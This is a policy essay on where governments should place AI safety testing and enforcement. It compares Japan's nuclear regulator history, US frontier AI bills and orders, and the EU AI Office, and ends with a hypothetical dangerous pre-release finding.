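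A regulator's independence can also weaken over time. In February 2023 the commissioners of Japan's nuclear regulator voted four to one for rules that fitted the government's plan to let reactors run for more than 60 years, with the geologist Ishiwatari Akira dissenting. The Diet then moved the limit on a reactor's lifetime into a law that METI administers. In 2012 the Diet's investigators had warned that renaming institutions would solve nothing by itself, and had asked for a permanent parliamentary committee to supervise the regulator.

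### A headquarters that exists to promote AI

The AI Promotion Act gives the AI Strategic Headquarters a similar conflict of purpose, because warning people against using a popular model would go against most of the statute. In Japanese Law Translation's version, Article 1 states the act's aim as promoting the development and use of AI, and Article 19 creates the headquarters to advance that aim. Article 4 tells the government to use AI in its own offices. The act addresses safety mainly in a paragraph of Article 3 that calls for transparency and other necessary measures because misuse could lead to crime, leaks of personal information or copyright infringement.

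Officials could reply that promotion requires safety, because a serious accident would turn the public against AI. This is true, and it was just as true of nuclear power. The trouble is that the people who decide seldom expect to be there when the accident happens. If there is a 2% chance of a serious accident each year, an official on a two-year posting has only about a 4% chance of facing one, while a delayed project causes complaints within weeks. (The 2% is invented, but any small figure gives the same result.)

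The parallel is weaker in other ways. NISA had legal powers that it did not use, whereas the headquarters has hardly any. METI and TEPCO had worked together for decades, while most companies that make frontier models are foreign, so Japanese officials have less reason to protect them. Officials may still hesitate to offend a company that controls access to its models. AI also changes too fast for the nuclear regulator's methods. A two-year review makes sense for a reactor that will run for 40 years, but an AI model may be obsolete before such a review ends.

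The nuclear case is a good argument for separating the people who judge a technology's dangers from the people who promote it, but a much weaker one for copying the Nuclear Regulation Authority. Adding safety to the purposes in Article 1 would be an easy first step, and would at least give cautious officials a legal provision to cite.

### The head of government's office

A team next to a president or prime minister can reach ministers and company chiefs within hours. On 4 October 2026, for example, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the Treasury secretary among its members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments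 but no dates.

By 3 December, 60 days after the announcement, all six companies had given the Force dates for their commitments (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Each is to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for technical controls by the end of January. Few ministries could have arranged this so quickly, but the commitments are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

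An office like this has little legal power over companies unless the legislature grants it. Trump's executive order of 2 June explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing (K&L Gates, *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, 2026) and let the head of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered". Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have required licences without a statute. The order instead asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026).

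Later in June, the administration instead applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced their removal from public access. The Center for American Progress concluded that the review system was now voluntary "in name only". The White House finished its testing framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Companies may not have seen the framework, which would make it hard to follow, and neither Congress nor the public can check whether officials apply it fairly.

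The conflict between promoting AI and keeping it safe also persists when the work moves to the centre of government. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes how Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested approving AI models much as the government approves medicines. The technology industry and other parts of the White House pushed back.

Defenders of this placement can argue that somebody has to weigh safety against growth, and that voters should be able to remove that person. This is a good reason to let the head of government decide whether to restrict a model, but a poor reason to put the testers in the same office, because voters can judge the decision only if they can trust the account of the testers' findings.

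### A line ministry

A ministry has a budget, permanent staff, a minister who answers to parliament, and laws to enforce. Even the White House had to rely on export-control law, which the Commerce Department mostly administers.

The three main proposals for regulating frontier AI in the US Congress would all put the regulator in Commerce. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*:

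| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Before release | No approval needed | Approval required | Models must meet government safety standards |
| Dangerous models | Government can block them | Government can block them | Government can block them |
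| Stage in early December 2026 | Revised bill | Introduced | Discussion draft |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest and would even let the Commerce Department's testing centre limit how fast a company's models gain abilities. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a broader draft bill from June that would write the testing centre into law and have the secretary appoint its director. That bill also includes measures on subjects such as cybersecurity, fraud and whistleblowers, and could override several state laws on frontier developers.

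The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July version of the FRONTIER Act gives the most detailed account of how such a regulator would work. A new under secretary for AI security would license private organisations to assess the largest developers. An organisation that judged a model to pose an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full written finding. The company could demand a quick hearing and go to court, and Congress would receive a copy of every order.

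But the Commerce Department exists to help American business, and its secretary would appoint the under secretary. NISA, Japan's former nuclear regulator, also had its own name and legal duties, but it was part of a ministry that wanted the nuclear industry to grow.

The proposal includes useful safeguards that NISA lacked, such as annual audits that companies must publish with sensitive parts removed, and a yearly report to Congress on whether the private assessors are independent of the industry. But the hearings, court review and copies to Congress apply only once the secretary has issued an order, so they mostly guard against a regulator that does too much. NISA's fault was failing to act. A duty to answer every referral in writing, giving reasons whenever the regulator decides not to act, would protect better against that.

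The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that, because there are only about five frontier AI companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new market of private firms. It also warned that a requirement to test before release is only as effective as the testing centre's ability to keep up.

The European Union has put its regulator inside its executive too. The AI Office is part of the European Commission's department for digital policy, which also funds AI research and encourages companies to use AI. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, restrict or withdraw them, and fine the providers. Commissioners may not take instructions from national governments, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a dangerous model. The AI Office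 is therefore better protected than NISA was, but it still shares a department with people whose job is to help European AI catch up.

### An independent regulator

The head of an independent regulator can refuse a minister's request without losing their job. This form therefore offers the best protection for enforcement, and probably for test results. Japan has also used it outside nuclear power. Its Fair Trade Commission, for example, warned NTT in 2000.

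A new AI regulator could easily take as long to set up as the nuclear regulator did, and by then it would face models much more capable than those it was designed for. AI also affects hospitals, banks and roads, which all have their own ministries. The regulator would have no seat in the cabinet, so if it disagreed with the health minister about hospitals, it would probably lose.

The slowness is partly avoidable. The nuclear authority spent most of its time writing standards and examining old sites in detail, but a regulator that can issue temporary orders can act before finishing a full review. The 45-day order in the FRONTIER Act would work just as well if an independent commission issued it.

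Expertise is a harder problem for Japan. Its institute is small, and making it a commission would not make its staff better at testing. They would face the same temptation as NISA to accept what companies told them. It would be quicker to give the institute some of the benefits of independence, such as a director with a fixed term and a right to publish findings without a minister's consent. An independent regulator makes more sense once the institute can run its own tests and the state has orders to enforce.

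### A divided arrangement with a small central unit

The work could also stay divided. An institute would test models, a ministry or regulator would enforce the rules, and each ministry would protect its own field. A unit of perhaps ten or twenty people near the prime minister would pass on findings, set deadlines for replies and take disagreements to the prime minister. This arrangement suits the different needs of the four functions and requires the least reorganisation.

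It also creates more places where a warning can get lost, and the precedents are not encouraging. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission was also a small central body. In the United States, the commerce secretary invited two White House officials to help manage the testing centre around April 2026. By October the White House planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to its own staff, and a White House official blamed coordination problems, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

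Both cases differ from the proposal in important ways. The Nuclear Safety Commission needed expertise and authority to second-guess engineering judgements, but neither is needed to notice that the health ministry has missed a deadline for replying. Under the American arrangement, several people jointly ran one organisation, whereas the proposal would give each function one owner.

The central unit would still fail if all its staff were on loan from ministries, because they would have to report their future bosses for missing deadlines. It would need at least a few staff whose careers don't depend on the ministries, and a leader who can get a same-day meeting with the prime minister or chief cabinet secretary.

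### A dangerous finding a week before release

Suppose Japan's AI safety institute finds on a Monday that a model due for release the following Monday can break into a widely used hospital records system. The American developer gave the institute early access under a voluntary agreement. Testers take two days to confirm the result, leaving five days before the release.

The same people need to be told, wherever the institute sits. The developer comes first, because it can postpone the release without asking anyone. The maker of the hospital software needs the technical details to write a patch. The health ministry and the National Cybersecurity Office need enough information to prepare hospitals, and whoever has legal power over the release needs the evidence. Foreign governments whose hospitals use the same software need a warning too. Only a few of these people should see the exact method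 of attack, because a leak would give it to criminals before the model was released.

The developer may well agree to wait, much as Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos in April. Where the government places AI safety work matters most if the developer replies that its safeguards are good enough.

| Placement | Who can act before Monday | Where delay is likely |
|---|---|---|
| Head of government's office | Prime minister, by calling the developer and instructing ministries | Arguments inside the office, and no power to order the developer |
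| Line ministry | A minister with power to issue orders, if the law provides one | Legal definitions, and persuading other ministries |
| Independent regulator | Commissioners, under their own powers | Procedure, and no authority over ministries |
| Divided arrangement | Each body within its own field | Passing the finding from one office to the next |

If the institute were in the prime minister's office, the prime minister could call the developer's chief executive on Wednesday afternoon, and ministries would start preparing hospitals the same day. Under present Japanese law, though, the developer could refuse the prime minister's request. The prime minister might also call late if the developer had just promised to build a data centre in Japan and some of the prime minister's staff wanted a second opinion on the tests.

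A line ministry with powers like those in the FRONTIER Act could do more. If an assessor took the full 72 hours to refer the finding, the minister would have it on Saturday morning, two days before the release. The minister could then issue a temporary order without notice if the danger met the legal definition. The July version defined it as a foreseeable risk that the model would contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Lawyers could spend the weekend arguing over whether a break-in at hospitals would reach that level. Placing government evaluators inside the company, as in the SAFE AI Act, would remove the wait for a referral, but lawyers could still dispute the order.

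Under the MONITOR Act's approach, the lawyers' argument would matter less because the company could not release the model until the government approved it. Slow officials would delay the release, along with that of every harmless model in the queue. If the government instead has to order a company to stop, slow officials allow the model to be released. In this case, that difference could easily matter more than where the regulator sits within government. The bill that Japan's government is preparing relies on orders, not approval.

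An independent regulator would not need a minister's agreement, but its commissioners would have to meet, hear the developer and write down their reasons. It could act by Friday if the law let the chair issue a temporary order for the other commissioners to review later. The hospitals might wait longer for a warning, because the regulator could send one to the health ministry but could not make the ministry pass it on.

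The result of the divided arrangement depends on whether the five offices receive the message in turn or all at once. If each keeps it for a day before passing it on, the last office finishes with it on the morning of the release. If the central unit tells all five on Wednesday, each has five days. The unit could ask for replies by Thursday evening and take any dispute to the chief cabinet secretary on Friday. The unit still could not stop the release unless one of the five offices had the power to do so.

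All four placements leave Japan with little control over a model's release in the United States, so its most useful step may be to contact the American government, which can act within days. In June that government abruptly banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic. A similar ban would keep a model from some attackers, but also from Japanese engineers who were using it to find flaws in their own systems.

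Japan might not get the week of early access. Conner lists as an open question whether the White House's framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the institute in Tokyo would first see the model at its public release.
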